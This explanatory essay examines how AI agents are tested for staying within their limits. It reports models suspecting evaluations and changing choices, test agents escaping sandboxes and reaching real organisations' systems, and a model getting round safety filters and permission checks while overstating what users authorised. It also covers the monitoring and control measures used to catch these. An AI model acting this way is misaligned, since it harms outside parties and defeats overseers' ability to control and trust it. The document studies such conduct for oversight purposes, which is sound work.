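Even if a model scored zero across 1,700 independent scenarios, its true rate could be as high as 0.18 per cent. But the scenarios share 26 sandboxes, much as a bomb's Skeets share canisters. If all the scenarios in each sandbox always had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 26 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 11 per cent. The real uncertainty lies between these two cases. Anthropic also used Siren to tune the automatic check, so the check may do better on it than on flaws its designers have not seen.

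### Agents that suspect a test

Trials of the M85 submunition did not predict its performance in Lebanon. Testing AI agents poses a further difficulty because an agent, unlike a submunition, can sometimes tell a test from real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

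A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic therefore used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a decision. According to the Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

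Knowing when an agent suspected a test could change how to read its results. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 scenarios, suspects a test in 960 of them and breaks its limits in 31, an overall rate of 3.1 per cent. If all 31 breaches are among the 960, the agent never broke its limits when it suspected nothing, but if they are all among the other 40, it did so 78 per cent of the time.

Publishing separate rates for scenarios that do and don't make the agent suspect a test would help, but those that don't may differ in other ways, such as offering less temptation. A better experiment would vary only the clues that a scenario is a test and compare the agent's behaviour with and without them.

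A sandbox can reveal a lot about its owner, and removing all the clues may be very difficult. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox with almost no outside network access and told it to find out how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. Because AISI told the agent to investigate, the experiment does not show how often agents do this unprompted.

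### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several cybersecurity tests affected people and organisations outside the tests. In one, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate for this test could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 per cent.

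Because the agent could reach the open internet, the boundary of the exercise depended largely on how it interpreted its task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design.

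Anthropic found four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had meant to cut off the internet and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

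A missing limit can go unnoticed for months, as the search for these cases shows. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests that also had internet access. It did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, of which the first stage flagged only 9.2 million for closer review. The search found no other cases as serious. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would not give a failure rate, because agents without internet access had no chance to enter an outside system.

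In July, OpenAI also disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The engineered limit was in place in that case but had an unknown flaw.

These incidents suggest that agents don't always behave better when they think they are in a test. Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that concerned the company, and each time only after stating that their environment was simulated.

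The models in the replay were right that the systems were simulated, so the replay may overstate what they would do if they knew the systems were real. But the models in the original incidents had also been told that their targets were simulated, when the targets were real. An agent that takes more risks in a simulation is dangerous whenever it mistakes real systems for simulated ones. Telling agents to treat every system as real is a sensible precaution, but checking the network connection before the test starts is safer.

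Anthropic has since added a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also reviewed recent internal tests of pre-release models and found that the models had made use of several misconfigured sandboxes but had not compromised any outside systems.

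### Rare breaches in everyday use

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 produced very different results from Siren. The model's system card describes rare cases in which it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (individual model outputs). The model's actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and the monitoring found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

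The same model misused outside resources in 12.7 per cent of Siren's scenarios. These figures are compatible because every Siren scenario has a weak boundary and a reason to cross it, while most everyday work has neither. The figures also use different units. If a task takes 100 completions and breaches are independent, a rate of 0.01 per cent per completion would affect about 1 per cent of tasks. At that rate, ten million completions would contain about 1,000 breaches.

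The monitoring figure covers only breaches that Anthropic detected. Its staff may also use the model differently from customers, whose permission systems may be less well maintained. A partner testing Mythos 5.1 outside the company saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

A single percentage for how well agents keep within their limits would be misleading, because the result depends on whether the boundary has a gap, whether crossing it would help with the task, and whether the percentage counts tasks or individual outputs.

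### Utah's limits on an AI prescriber

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes its limits in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

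The short list limits the target class and keeps the system from prescribing an opioid, for example. It cannot ensure that the patient has acne or that the system chooses the best treatment on the list. But a mistake with a cream is usually less serious than one with a powerful drug, so the list limits the damage even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but a renewal continues treatment a patient is already receiving. Nolla's system has far fewer options but makes a more independent decision.

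The acne pilot widens the AI's freedom in stages, as Australian guidance recommends for agents generally, but the evidence at each stage is modest. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. If there are none in the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. A harmful reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would have only a 39 per cent chance of appearing among the first 500.

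Moving from approval to later review also means the physician may no longer be able to stop a bad prescription before the patient starts treatment. The physician can still contact the patient and correct the system.

Weekly samples can take a long time to reveal an uncommon fault. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week, four of them are wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The chance of catching at least one error each week is about 19 per cent, so finding the first error would take more than five weeks on average. Checking some prescriptions because they look unusual could reveal the fault sooner, but estimating the overall error rate still requires a random sample.

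### Stopping instead of finding a way round

Companies have begun to treat staying within a task as a condition for releasing a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

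Shelving the model was costly, which is evidence that OpenAI took its tests seriously. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A developer that keeps revising a model until it passes can end up fitting the model to the test, so the successor to a failed model needs to be tested on some new scenarios as well as the old ones.

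Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires models to fail a task they cannot finish within their limits rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft also requires models to accept shutdown, and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it in September, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models will follow it.

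To follow such a rule, an AI agent has to recognise when an alternative is a workaround. For example, a payment agent that could split an invoice to stay below a cap would need to know why the company set the cap.

The rule also causes problems when the limit is wrong. If a company accidentally leaves a legitimate supplier off its list, an agent that follows the rule will not pay that supplier, and a delivery may arrive late. If the agent reports the missing permission, a person can correct the list without giving the agent power to change it. Developers should also score this kind of stop as a success in their tests. If they reward only finished tasks, an agent that works around the limit will score higher than one that asks for permission.
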